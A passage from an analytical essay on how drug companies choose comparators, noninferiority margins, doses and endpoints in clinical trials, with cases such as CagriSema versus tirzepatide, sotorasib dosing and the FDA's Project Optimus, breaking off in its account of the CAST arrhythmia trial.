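The comparator determines what a trial measures. Suppose that, relative to a placebo, a new drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points, the best drug on sale by 10, and an older drug by 6. The new drug will look better than a placebo or the older drug, and worse than the best one. Economic theory predicts that its maker will choose a placebo if the regulator allows it, and otherwise the older drug. But there are also sound scientific reasons to use a placebo, and companies sometimes test their drugs against the best one on sale.

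### The case for a placebo

The main scientific argument for a placebo concerns assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish a working drug from an inert one. A trial can easily lose this ability when patients forget their tablets, recover without treatment, or have too mild a disease to improve much. A tie between two antidepressants therefore proves little. A clear win over a placebo is more convincing, because an insensitive trial would be unlikely to produce one.

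The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical standards, set out this argument in 2000 in its guideline E10. Under E10, a company that wants to show that its new drug is similar to an old one, without using a placebo group, must show that the old drug has reliably beaten a placebo in past trials and that the new trial closely resembles those trials. This is hard to show for depression. The problem doesn't arise if the new drug beats the old one, because that result shows the trial could detect a difference.

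A company can also compare the new drug with both an old drug and a placebo in the same trial. If the old drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the new drug has probably failed. If neither beats the placebo, the trial probably wasn't able to detect an effective drug.

Placebo-controlled trials can also be much smaller. If patients' blood pressure changes have a standard deviation of 14 points, a trial of about 130 people has a 90 percent chance of detecting the new drug's 8-point advantage over a placebo. A trial comparing the new drug with the best one would need about 2,000 people to have the same chance of detecting the best drug's 2-point advantage. The smaller trial costs less, finishes sooner and exposes fewer people to a drug that may not work. The placebo group also shows how often headaches or nausea occur without the drug.

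### The case against a placebo

The ethical objection to placebo controls is that patients in the placebo group go without a treatment that works. Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known code of research ethics, researchers must test a new treatment against the best proven one. *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, a study of Chinese cancer trials, cites this rule. The current version of the Declaration, from October 2024, allows researchers to use a placebo if no proven treatment exists. They may also use a placebo, or a treatment weaker than the best, if they have compelling scientific reasons and the patients will face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm.

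E10 also rules out a placebo, with rare exceptions, when an existing treatment prevents death or lasting injury. So both documents would forbid giving pneumonia patients a placebo instead of antibiotics, and both could allow a placebo for hay fever. But the Declaration treats a placebo as an exception that needs a compelling reason, while E10 generally accepts one if patients risk only discomfort and have freely agreed to it. The Declaration isn't law, and in 2008 the FDA removed it from its rules on foreign trials.

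It is often unclear how good a treatment must be before it is wrong to withhold it from patients in a trial. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* discusses this for abiraterone and enzalutamide, two drugs for advanced prostate cancer. The companies first tested them against a placebo in men whose cancer had worsened after chemotherapy, for whom doctors already had several modestly effective treatments. In the enzalutamide trial, at least 61 percent of the placebo group received another treatment after their cancer progressed. The reviewers consider the placebo acceptable in these trials, though debatable, and think the trials probably overestimated the gain in survival. They consider a placebo inappropriate in the later trials, which gave the drugs before chemotherapy.

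A doctor choosing among five approved drugs learns little from trials that compare each one with a placebo. Dunn, Mandl and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Industry Sponsorship on Comparator Selection in Trial Registrations*, looked at 228 drug trials in children with conditions such as epilepsy, depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The drug was compared with another drug in 8 percent of the industry-funded trials and 17 percent of the others. None of the 47 autism trials made such a comparison, reasonably, since autism had few drugs worth comparing. But these comparisons were also rare for conditions with well-established drugs. Since independent researchers seldom made them either, commercial motives can explain only part of the shortage.

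### How a noninferiority trial works

When a placebo would be unethical, a company can try to show that its drug is better than an existing one, or only that it is not worse by more than a set margin, which is called noninferiority. Companies often prefer noninferiority trials, because if the two drugs are about equally good, even a very large trial can't show that the new one is superior.

The company first works out how effective the existing drug is. Suppose earlier trials show that the best blood pressure drug beats a placebo by 10 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 12. To be cautious, the company assumes an effect of 8 points. It then decides how much of that effect its own drug must keep. If it chooses half, the margin is 4 points.

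The company next gives the new drug to 400 patients and the best existing drug to another 400. Suppose the new drug lowers blood pressure by 1 point less than the existing one, with a confidence interval from 3 points less to 1 point more. The worst plausible shortfall, 3 points, is smaller than the margin of 4, so the new drug is noninferior. The company can also argue that its drug would have beaten a placebo, although the trial had no placebo group.

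The conclusion is sound only if the margin and the comparator were well chosen. The table shows a drug's chance of passing a trial of this size at different levels of true effectiveness.

| New drug's true advantage over a placebo | Against the best drug (10 points), margin of 4 | Against the best drug, margin of 7 | Against the older drug (6 points), margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
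| 8 points | 52% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 6 points | 3% | 85% | 85% |
| 5 points | under 1% | 52% | 52% |

With a noninferiority margin of 7 points, a drug half as effective as the best one passes about half the time. Such a drug can even be both "noninferior" and significantly worse in the same trial. If it came out 4 points worse, with a confidence interval from 2 to 6, it would be significantly worse because the interval excludes 0, and noninferior because the interval stays below 7.

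The last two columns are identical. In both trials, the new drug must beat a placebo by more than about 3 points, because 10 minus 7 and 6 minus 3 are both 3. A company that chooses the older drug as its comparator can therefore set a margin that looks strict, at half that drug's effect, and still have a test as easy as a comparison with the best drug using a very loose margin. Giving the best drug at too low a dose would make the test easier in a similar way.

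Careless trials can help the sponsor too. If a third of the patients in each group stop taking their tablets, a true gap of 6 points between the drugs shrinks to about 4. This would hurt the sponsor in a superiority trial, but in a noninferiority trial it makes a worse drug more likely to pass. If each drug that passes becomes the comparator for the next, standards can also slip over time, which statisticians call biocreep. If the best drug is 10 points better than a placebo and each new drug is 2 points worse than the last, the fifth successor will be no better than a placebo.

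### How often companies take on a rival

Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials*, examined 577 trials registered in 2006 and involving the 15 companies that sponsored the most trials. Of these, 187 used a placebo control and 105 compared different doses or ways of giving the same treatment. The remaining 285 had another active control, but in 47 percent of those, every product compared belonged to one company. So at most about 150 of the 577 trials compared one company's product with another's. Two or more companies jointly sponsored a comparison of their rival products in only 18 trials.

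Flacco and colleagues examined head-to-head trials with at least 100 patients, drawn from a random half of the trials published in 2011. Of the 319 trials they found, 249 compared products from different companies, but only three compared the drugs of two companies that shared the cost. A company that pays alone can choose a design that favours its own drug, whereas a rival that shares the cost has a reason to object to such a design.

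Companies funded 182 of the 319 trials, and 83 percent of those favoured the newer treatment, compared with 59 percent of the trials funded by nonprofit bodies. Of the 57 company-funded trials that aimed to show noninferiority or equivalence (that neither drug was better by more than a set margin), 55 succeeded.

Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, replied that such trials usually succeed whoever funds them. In their own collection of 175 comparisons, published between 1993 and 2009, 83 percent favoured the newer treatment, with no important difference between funders. In the 2011 sample, only 20 of the 28 noninferiority and equivalence trials without industry funding succeeded. Soonawala and colleagues found no sign in their own data that a gap between funders had been growing, so the gap in the 2011 sample may be partly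 due to chance.

Noninferiority designs explain little of industry sponsors' overall advantage. Companies used noninferiority or equivalence designs in 31 percent of their trials, not much more than the 24 percent for nonprofit bodies. In Flacco and colleagues' analysis, industry-funded trials had 2.8 times the odds of a favourable result, both before and after adjustment for design and sample size.

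A record of 55 out of 57 is still striking, because anyone who knew the type of trial and the funder could have predicted almost every result. The reason may be innocent, since about 56 of 57 trials would succeed if the drugs really were equally good and the trials were as powerful as the one in the first column of the table. But loose margins, weak comparators or unpublished failures could produce the same record, and we can't tell from the number of successes which explanation is right.

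### Weak comparators in cancer trials

To find out how often the comparator is too weak, researchers have to decide what the control group should have received. Hilal, Sonbol and Prasad did this in *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) for cancer drugs that the FDA approved between January 2013 and July 2018. They based the standard treatment on guidelines and research available a year before each trial began enrolling, so they didn't blame companies for failing to foresee later advances.

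Of 95 approvals based on randomised trials, 16 (17 percent) relied on a trial with a suboptimal control group. In 11 of these trials, the control treatment was known to be inferior to another available one, or the protocol ruled out a combination that patients should have had. In four others, doctors could choose the control treatment, but only from a list that left out a recommended drug. Fifteen of the 16 trials were international. The best treatment may have been unavailable or too expensive in some of the countries, but the companies chose where to run the trials.

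*Limitations in Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approvals*, a later review by Hilal and colleagues, covers approvals from June 2014 to July 2019. It found a suboptimal control group in 31 of 123 randomised trials, or 25 percent. Its period overlaps with the earlier review's by four years, so the rise from 17 to 25 percent is poor evidence that comparators got worse.

A newer study, *Comparator choice in clinical trials of cancer drugs and recommendation categories* (Glaus, Meier and colleagues, 2026), applied a stricter standard. It checked whether the comparators in trials behind FDA approvals from 2010 to 2024 were treatments that Germany's Federal Joint Committee had named as appropriate. Many drugs have several groups of patients, such as those who have already had another treatment and those who haven't. Of 110 approved uses, 51 percent had an appropriate comparator for at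 least one group, and 32 percent had an inappropriate one for at least one group.

Some of these comparators were reasonable when the trial began. One comparator classed as inappropriate was vemurafenib, an older melanoma drug given alone, in a trial of a newer pair, encorafenib and binimetinib. The German committee wanted a comparison with another pair, but the trial started enrolling at the end of 2013, just before the FDA approved the first such pair. Hilal and colleagues' method allows for this kind of change, which may be one reason their figures are lower.

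Testing a drug against a weak comparator seems to do little harm to its standing with American doctors. Glaus, Meier and colleagues also looked at how the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines US cancer doctors widely use, graded the evidence for these drugs. On average, 46 percent of the patient groups with an appropriate comparator received the top grade, compared with 40 percent of those with an inappropriate one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If guideline panels don't give a drug a lower grade for beating a weak comparator, its maker has less reason to choose a strong one.

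### CagriSema against tirzepatide

In February 2026, a trial that Novo Nordisk had designed and paid for failed to show that the company's experimental weight-loss drug, CagriSema, was noninferior to a rival drug. CagriSema combines semaglutide, the ingredient in Novo Nordisk's existing drug Wegovy, with a newer substance called cagrilintide. The trial, REDEFINE 4, compared it with the full 15 mg dose of tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Zepbound.

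Novo Nordisk's *CagriSema demonstrated 23% weight loss in an open-label head-to-head REDEFINE 4 trial* (2026) reports a comparison of CagriSema with tirzepatide in 809 people with obesity. CagriSema missed the target for noninferiority to tirzepatide. If everyone had kept to their treatment, CagriSema would have reduced weight by 23.0 percent after 84 weeks and tirzepatide by 25.5 percent. Counting people whether or not they kept to it, the reductions were 20.2 and 23.6 percent.

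The announcement doesn't give the margin, and the company's chief scientist, Martin Holst Lange, declined to explain how the trial measured noninferiority, according to BioSpace's *Novo’s CagriSema Falls to Lilly’s Zepbound in Daring Head-to-Head Test*. But a rough calculation shows the margin was fairly strict. If individual weight loss had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, the confidence interval for CagriSema's shortfall would run from about 1 to 4 points. In Lilly's first large obesity trial, 15 mg of tirzepatide beat a placebo by about 18 points. A margin that kept only half of that effect would have been 9 points, which CagriSema would have met easily.

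After an earlier trial, Novo Nordisk made one change that could have helped its drug, extending REDEFINE 4 to 84 weeks to give patients more time to lose weight. Holst Lange said several things could explain why CagriSema did worse than tirzepatide. Patients knew which drug they were taking, which may have favoured the better-known one, and more of them reached the full dose of tirzepatide than of CagriSema. He also accepted that tirzepatide may have worked better in these patients.

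Lilly had already compared tirzepatide with semaglutide in a similar trial, SURMOUNT-5. The 751 participants, all with obesity, each took the highest dose they could tolerate of one drug or the other (American College of Cardiology, *SURMOUNT-5*, 2025), so Lilly tested its drug against the full approved dose of its main rival. People on tirzepatide lost 20.2 percent of their weight, and those on semaglutide lost 13.7 percent (Hand, *Tirzepatide outperforms semaglutide for weight loss*).

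Tirzepatide thus won both the trial its maker funded and the one a rival funded, whereas with the antipsychotics the winner tended to change with the sponsor. The two trials tested it against different products, but REDEFINE 4 is particularly convincing because the company whose drug lost designed it. Suppose a company's trials favour its drug 95 percent of the time when the drug is at least as good as its rival, and 70 percent when it is worse. A win then multiplies the odds that the drug is at least as good by only about 1.4, while a loss divides them by 6.

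REDEFINE 4 also shows that a sponsor will sometimes risk a fair comparison with a rival drug even when no regulator requires one. Novo Nordisk had applied for FDA approval two months earlier based on two placebo-controlled trials, so it didn't need to beat tirzepatide to sell CagriSema. But it did need to persuade doctors, insurers and investors to prefer CagriSema to a very successful rival, which is when the theory predicts stronger tests. The result sent Novo Nordisk's shares down about 15 percent before the market opened. The company couldn't easily have hidden the result, because EU market rules require listed companies to disclose information likely to move their share price.

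One trial is weak evidence of how often companies take such risks. The six other REDEFINE trials in the announcement all have a placebo group, including one with 7,000 patients that counts heart attacks and similar events. In September 2026, the company reported that CagriSema beat tirzepatide, this time in people with diabetes and with a low dose of each drug, according to KSL's *Novo says CagriSema tops Lilly rival in diabetes patients for weight loss*. Novo Nordisk also lists a diabetes trial that compares the two drugs at full dose.

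### When someone else names the comparator

Since 2011, Germany's Federal Joint Committee, rather than the drug company, has chosen the comparator that helps to determine the price of most new drugs. The committee, which decides what the country's public health insurance covers, usually names the established treatment that German insurers already pay for, though it can also name supportive care or watchful waiting. The company sets the price for the first six months. After that, the price depends on how much better the drug is than the comparator, and a drug that hasn't been compared with it gets a lower price.

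If companies respond to what buyers demand, this rule should lead them to use the comparators that the committee wants. Glaus, Herrle and colleagues (2026), in *The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, checked 321 uses of new drugs that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2024. In 58 percent, the company had tested the drug against the appropriate comparator in at least one group of patients, including 36 percent where it had done so in every group. In another 27 percent, the company had used only inappropriate comparators, sometimes with no comparator for some groups. The remaining 15 percent relied on single-arm trials, in which everyone takes the new drug. The results somewhat favor companies, because the researchers didn't check whether a trial used the right comparator correctly, for example at a proper dose.

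The share of uses with an appropriate comparator in at least one group also fell, from 25 of 32 for drugs approved in 2011 and 2012 to 14 of 36 for those approved in 2023 and 2024. Companies must have planned most of the trials behind the earliest approvals before the German rule took effect, and the later ones when they knew about it, so the trend is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The decline has several possible explanations. Single-arm trials rose from 1 of the 32 uses to 9 of the 36 as regulators accepted them for more drugs, though the decline remained after Glaus, Herrle and colleagues adjusted for type of disease and approval route. The committee also usually names the comparator years after the trial began, and by then the standard treatment may have changed. A company can ask for advice earlier, but it is planning a trial for the whole world, and it may lose less money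 from a lower price in Germany than from a larger trial that delays sales everywhere. Nobody knows what companies would have done without the rule, so it may still have prevented a steeper decline.

The results also vary widely between diseases under the same rule. All 8 prostate cancer drugs had an appropriate comparator for at least one group of patients, but only 7 of 20 drugs for the most common type of lung cancer did, and only 1 of 14 for lymphoma.

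The European Union has applied a similar idea since January 2025, when it began joint clinical assessments of new cancer drugs and of gene and cell therapies. Drugs for rare diseases will follow in 2028 and all other new drugs in 2030. Each member country says which comparisons it needs, the assessors combine these requests into a single list, and the company must submit evidence for every comparison on it. The assessors' report describes the evidence, and each country decides whether the drug is worth paying for.

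Standard treatments differ between countries, so the list can contain more comparators than one trial could include. A company may have to compare its drug with the others indirectly. If its drug beat a placebo by 8 points in one trial and a rival beat a placebo by 10 in another, the company can estimate that the rival is 2 points better. But nobody assigned patients to one trial or the other at random, so differences between the two trials' patients could account for those 2 points.

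The company also receives the list late, after it has applied for approval and usually after its main trial has finished. It can ask European assessors for advice while planning the trial, but places are limited and the advice isn't binding. The German and European systems can therefore make choosing a poor comparator expensive for the company, but they can't prevent it.

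## Which doses does the sponsor test, for its own drug and for the rival?

A company that compares its drug with a rival has to choose two doses, and either choice can decide the result. The rival will look weak if its dose is too low and toxic if its dose is too high. The dose tested for the company's own drug normally becomes the dose on the label, so that choice also matters long after the trial.

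### The rival's dose

Some of the earliest evidence comes from *A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Rochon, Gurwitz and colleagues, 1994), which reviewed 56 arthritis trials of ibuprofen-type painkillers, all with links to a manufacturer. When the sponsor's drug and its rival were not given at equivalent doses, the sponsor's drug usually had the higher dose. Sixteen trials reported that the sponsor's drug worked better than its rival, 40 that it worked about as well, and none that it worked less well.

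A higher dose should also cause more side effects. But 22 of the trials described one drug as less toxic, and in 19 of those it was the sponsor's drug. The data supported the claim in only 12 of the 22. So the higher dose may have helped the sponsor's drug relieve pain, while the write-up played down its side effects. Rochon and colleagues found only nine trials without a manufacturer's involvement, too few to show whether independent researchers mismatched doses as often.

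A company whose main claim is that its drug has fewer side effects gains more from setting the rival's dose too high than too low. Haloperidol, an old schizophrenia drug, can cause tremor, stiffness and restlessness, and companies promoted the newer antipsychotics as less likely to do so. Safer (2002), in *Design and Reporting Modifications in Industry-Sponsored Comparative Psychopharmacology Trials*, found at least eight trials, sponsored by three companies, that used 20 mg or more of haloperidol a day, when the usual dose was 4 to 10 mg. Higher doses cause more movement disorders and lead more patients to drop out, without controlling symptoms any better. One meta-analysis that Safer cites found worse symptom scores above 12 mg than below it, so an excessive dose could make haloperidol look less effective as well as harder to tolerate.

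Some of the companies may simply have followed the practice of the time. The earliest studies that Safer cites against high doses appeared between 1988 and 1991, and three of the eight trials came out in 1990. That excuse is much weaker for the two trials published in 1999.

Companies can also change how fast patients reach a dose, or when they take it. Safer describes a sponsored trial in which more than half the patients on a rival antidepressant, fluoxetine, were taking 40 mg a day by the third week, an unusually rapid increase. In another trial, patients took the older drug amitriptyline twice a day and were drowsy in the daytime as a result. A trial of olanzapine underdosed its rival, clozapine, giving an average of 201 mg a day, which Safer calls clearly substandard. But Safer picked these cases to illustrate the tactics, so they don't show how common the tactics are.

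Even a normal number of milligrams of a rival drug can be too low a dose if patients take it by a route that absorbs it poorly. *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents* (Johansen and Gotzsche, 1999) examined trials comparing fluconazole, then a new drug, with amphotericin B in cancer patients with low white blood cell counts. Of the patients on amphotericin B, 79 percent took it by mouth, although the gut absorbs it poorly. Three large trials also pooled their amphotericin B results with those of nystatin, which doesn't work in such patients. *Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties about the relative merits* (Mann and Djulbegovic, James Lind Library, 2012) treats the choice of route as another way of giving a rival too low a dose.

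Other comparisons have been more even. Stefansdottir, De Bruin and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled trials of COX-2 inhibitors*, looked at trials from 1995 to 2009 that compared celecoxib or rofecoxib (Vioxx) with older painkillers. In the celecoxib trials, the median dose was twice the drug's standard daily dose for both celecoxib and the older drugs. In the rofecoxib trials, it was the standard dose for rofecoxib but twice the standard dose for the older drugs, which would tend to make rofecoxib look safer. The doses became more alike over time, though the trends were weak enough to be due to chance.

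Some drugs are a mixture of two mirror-image molecules, and a company can sell one of the two as a new drug. *Evaluation of Trials Comparing Single-Enantiomer Drugs to Their Racemic Precursors* covers 185 trials that compared such a new drug with the original mixture. The doses were the same in 64 percent of the trials, higher for the new drug in 10 percent and higher for the old one in 18 percent. But if only one of the two molecules works and the old drug is half of each, equal doses give patients on the new drug twice as much of the active ingredient. Only 56 of the trials disclosed industry funding or authors with industry ties, so the figures are weak evidence about sponsors in particular. Some sponsors do give a strong rival its full dose, as Novo Nordisk did with tirzepatide in REDEFINE 4.

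### How companies find the highest tolerable dose

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes as the dose rises. Every drug has at least two such curves, one for benefit and one for harm, and the best dose depends on both. With traditional chemotherapy, which poisons dividing cells, the two rise together because a higher dose kills more of the tumour and more healthy tissue. It therefore made sense for doctors to give the maximum tolerated dose, which is the most that patients could stand.

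Companies and academic researchers usually look for the maximum tolerated dose with a method called the 3+3 design. Doctors give three patients a low dose and watch for intolerable side effects, known as dose-limiting toxicities, over a short course of treatment. If none of the three has one, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the doctors go higher only if all three tolerate it. Once two patients at the same dose have had such a side effect, the doctors stop, and the next lower dose is normally the maximum tolerated dose.

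With so few patients, luck has a large influence. Suppose 40 percent of patients can't tolerate a certain dose. There is a 22 percent chance that the first three all tolerate it, and a further 9 percent chance that one of them doesn't but the next three do. So the trial will move past this dose about 31 percent of the time. The choice of dose also doesn't depend on whether the drug shrinks tumours. And a short course can miss side effects that build up over months of treatment.

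Many newer cancer drugs block a particular molecule. Once a dose blocks nearly all of that molecule, a higher dose can add little benefit but still cause more side effects by acting elsewhere in the body. Pharmacy Times' *Project Optimus and Its Impact on the Oncology Treatment Landscape* (2025) gives the example of osimertinib, AstraZeneca's lung cancer drug. In its first trial, between 43 and 58 percent of patients responded at each dose from 20 to 240 mg, with no clear trend, and no dose caused dose-limiting toxicity.

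The 3+3 design has nevertheless remained common. The first human trials of about two-thirds of 67 new cancer treatments that the FDA approved between 2018 and 2023 used it, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Dose Optimization For Oncology Therapies*. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology* cites a report that nearly half the patients in late-stage trials of small-molecule targeted cancer therapies needed a lower dose because of side effects.

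### Why a company might still choose the higher dose

Suppose that a new cancer drug shrinks tumours in a share of patients given by

response rate = 50% × dose / (dose + 60 mg)

and that the rate of severe side effects is simply proportional to the dose. Suppose also that existing treatment shrinks tumours in 30 percent of patients. The company plans a trial of 100 patients, all taking the new drug, and needs a confidence interval that lies wholly above 30 percent. That requires at least 40 responses.

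| Daily dose | Patients whose tumours shrink | Patients with severe side effects | Chance that the trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mg | 25% | 2.5% | under 1% |
| 120 mg | 33% | 5% | 10% |
| 240 mg | 40% | 10% | 54% |
| 480 mg | 44% | 20% | 84% |
| 960 mg | 47% | 40% | 94% |

Raising the dose from 60 to 240 mg helps 15 more patients in every 100 and severely harms about 8 more. Raising it from 240 to 960 mg helps only 7 more and severely harms 30 more. Most patients and doctors would probably prefer 240 mg. But the company's chance of success is 54 percent at that dose and 94 percent at 960 mg, so it has a strong reason to choose 960 mg unless the side effects would prevent approval.

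The company could test both doses first. With about 40 patients on each dose, it would have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference in severe side effects, but it would need about 1,000 on each to have the same chance of detecting the difference in response rates. The larger trial could take years, and a competitor might reach the market first. The company also doesn't know the curves for response and side effects in advance. If it picks a dose that is too low, it may abandon a good drug, whereas doctors can often reduce a dose that is too high for patients who can't tolerate it.

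### How often the dose turns out to be wrong

James Cross and colleagues at the FDA studied 354 drugs of all kinds approved between 1980 and 1999 and found that the recommended dose changed after approval for 21 percent of them. Of those changes, 70 percent were reductions for safety reasons, according to Relias Media's *Studies find new drug dosages often too high* (2002). Cross had earlier presented slightly higher figures of 22 and 80 percent at a conference, as reported in The Pharma Letter's *US educated consumers and Rx dosing changes*. These figures imply that about one drug in six or seven had its recommended dose reduced for safety reasons after approval.

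The true share of excessive doses could well be higher, because a label usually changes only if somebody notices a problem or tests a lower dose. Drugs approved in the late 1990s were more than three times as likely to have their dose changed as those approved in the early 1980s, even though they had been on sale for less time. Closer monitoring and worse initial doses could each explain part of the increase.

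The FDA now often requires more dosing studies as a condition of approving a cancer drug. Grace Collins and colleagues at Friends of Cancer Research, an American advocacy group, studied 132 new cancer drugs approved from 2012 to 2022. Craven (2023), in *FDA using postmarketing requirements for oncology drugs more often*, reports that 78 of them, or 59 percent, came with at least one required study related to dosing. Only 29 of the 165 required studies, or 18 percent, involved varying the dose itself, so the FDA didn't necessarily doubt the main dose of all 78 drugs. Nearly half of the studies concerned patients' characteristics, such as poor kidney function, and another 29 percent concerned outside factors, such as other medicines.

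In the best-known figure from this research, the share of requirements calling for tests of lower doses rose from 18.2 percent in 2012–2015 to 71.4 percent in 2020–2022. These percentages probably refer to the 29 studies that varied the dose, so the counts could be as small as 2 out of 11 and 5 out of 7. Clinical Leader describes them as shares of all dosing requirements, which can't be right, because outside factors alone accounted for 52 percent of those requirements in the later period. The FDA did become more interested in lower doses, but the rise is based on only a few drugs.

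These studies are also slow. Those that tested a lower dose took a median of five years to complete, and in the meantime patients keep taking a dose that may be too high.

### Sotorasib

In 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval to sotorasib, Amgen's pill for lung cancers with a particular mutation in the KRAS gene. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on early evidence while it collects more. Sotorasib was the first drug of its kind, and the approved dose was 960 mg a day.

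Amgen had tested doses from 180 to 960 mg, and patients had much the same amount of drug in their blood at every dose, apparently because most of the extra drug never reached the bloodstream. Responses showed no clear relationship with dose either, and the FDA's reviewers wrote that they did not consider 960 mg "to be optimized", according to Pharmacy Times. Patients with the most drug in their blood did worse than those with less, but this is poor evidence that the drug harmed them, because sicker patients may clear a drug from their bodies more slowly.

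The FDA approved the 960 mg dose anyway, but required Amgen to compare it with 240 mg in a randomised trial, which enrolled about 200 patients. Tumours shrank in about 33 percent of patients on 960 mg and 25 percent of those on 240 mg, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to settle whether the lower dose was as good, so the label stayed at 960 mg. If the doses had been compared before approval, Amgen would have had to justify the higher one.

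### Do companies now compare doses before approval?

Sotorasib helped prompt Project Optimus, which the FDA launched in 2021 to change how companies choose doses of cancer drugs. According to the agency's description, *Project Optimus*, the old approach, based on chemotherapy, too often leads companies to start their main trials before they understand the dose. The programme encourages companies to discuss dosing with the FDA early and to randomly assign patients to one of several doses.

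In guidance finalised in August 2024, the FDA recommends that companies directly compare more than one dose in a trial that measures both activity against the tumour and side effects. The trial can be fairly small and use response rates, and blinding may reduce bias. The guidance isn't binding, but the FDA can put a trial on hold if the company hasn't adequately justified the doses in it. In an earlier draft, from January 2023, the FDA also said that being in one of its fast-track programmes didn't excuse a company from finding the right dose.

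Mark Ratain and Garth Strohbehn, two cancer researchers, point out in *Ignore at your own risk* (The Cancer Letter, 2023) that international guidance had covered dose-response studies since 1994, but many companies and investigators either didn't know about it or ignored it.

Some companies now make the comparison. Pharmacy Times describes three recent cases in which the FDA approved the lower of two doses. The figures below give the lower dose first.

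| Drug and cancer | Doses compared | Tumours shrank | A notable side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarlatamab, small-cell lung cancer | 10 and 100 mg | 40% and 32% | Immune-related nerve toxicity: 8% and 28% |
| Trastuzumab deruxtecan, HER2-mutant lung cancer | 5.4 and 6.4 mg/kg | 50% and 56% | Lung inflammation: 15% and 32% |
| Sunvozertinib, EGFR-mutant lung cancer | 200 and 300 mg | 46% and 46% | Severe diarrhoea: 2.2% and 21% |

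Amgen, which sold sotorasib at 960 mg, tested two doses of a later drug, tarlatamab, before approval. Dizal had already won approval for sunvozertinib in China in 2023 at 300 mg, but American patients now get 200 mg. In each case, the drop in side effects with the lower dose is much clearer than the effect on tumours, as one would expect from fairly small trials.

Project Optimus's contribution is harder to judge. The companies behind trastuzumab deruxtecan registered their dose comparison in late 2020, before the programme began. A dose of 6.4 mg/kg had already caused lung inflammation in 26 percent of patients in an earlier trial. Three successes also can't show how many companies still test only one dose. AACR says first-in-human trials still don't often use designs that respond to a drug's benefits as well as its side effects, partly because these designs are complicated.

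### Habit or strategy?

Cancer researchers test high doses at least partly out of habit. Doctors developed the practice for chemotherapy, where it was reasonable, and academic investigators with no drug to sell have followed it too. Ratain and Strohbehn say that "more is better" has become almost a religion among oncologists, and that some patients worry that a drug without side effects isn't working.

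Testing high doses has also hurt companies. In 2022 FDA officials said that high doses may have contributed to worse survival among patients taking PI3K inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, in the companies' own trials (The Cancer Letter's *Oncologists, advocates, FDA call for an end to MTD* (2022)). That September, FDA advisers voted against three cancer drugs out of concern that the risks outweighed the benefits at the proposed doses. At least one shareholder lawsuit followed. A company choosing doses purely to win approval should have avoided these failures, unless it misjudged the side effects or decided that speed was worth the risk.

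But chemotherapy can't explain why the doses of so many other kinds of drug came down after approval in Cross's study. It also can't explain the doses chosen for rival drugs. Risperidone's dose varied with the sponsor in some of the trials that Heres and colleagues examined, and the dosing errors in the haloperidol trials favored the sponsors. The economic theory therefore predicts the dose companies choose for a rival drug better than the dose they choose for their own. For their own drug, haste, caution about underdosing and old habits would lead to much the same choice.

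Ratain and Strohbehn note that once a drug is on sale, most companies would gain nothing by showing that half or a quarter of the approved dose works as well. If insurers pay by the milligram, that finding could cost a company much of its revenue. Health systems that pay for the drugs have the opposite incentive, since a trial of a lower dose can save more on drugs than it costs to run. Britain's public research funder has paid for one such trial with the National Health Service, and the Netherlands has set up a revolving fund for more.

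## What counts as success: how do surrogate and composite endpoints change the answer?

After choosing a comparator and doses, a company must decide what counts as success. It can wait for outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or a heart attack, or use a surrogate endpoint that stands in for them. It can also combine several events into a composite endpoint, which a patient reaches when any one of them happens. Surrogate and composite endpoints let a smaller trial reach a statistically significant result, but they can also make a drug look better than it is.

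### Why trials use surrogates

Cancer trials rely heavily on two surrogates. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30 percent, and progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Both usually stand in for overall survival, the time until death from any cause.

A trial needs far fewer patients to show an effect on progression than on survival. Rahimzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)*, pooled 194 randomised trials supporting Swiss approvals. On average, the new drugs cut the rate of progression or recurrence by 45 percent and the death rate by 24 percent. A trial with two equal groups would need about 120 progressions or recurrences to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the first effect, and about 560 deaths to have the same chance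 of detecting the second. The deaths would also take longer to accumulate.

*Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* gives two more reasons to use surrogates. Some tumours are too rare for a large trial, and patients whose cancer progresses often go on to several other treatments, which can make a real difference in survival harder to detect. It also cites a study in which a third of the drugs were first approved on surrogates at least four years before there was evidence on survival. The review of prostate cancer drugs discussed earlier, *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, cites an analysis that found that the time saved was fairly limited. Both findings could be right if surrogates save years for some drugs and little time for the rest.

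### The CAST trial

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they also have frequent extra heartbeats. Drugs that suppress the extra beats might therefore save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which had US government funding, tested whether they do.

Patients first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to see whether any suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989, a drug had suppressed them in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those patients entered the randomised comparison of the drugs with a placebo. So every patient in the comparison had already had a good result on the surrogate.

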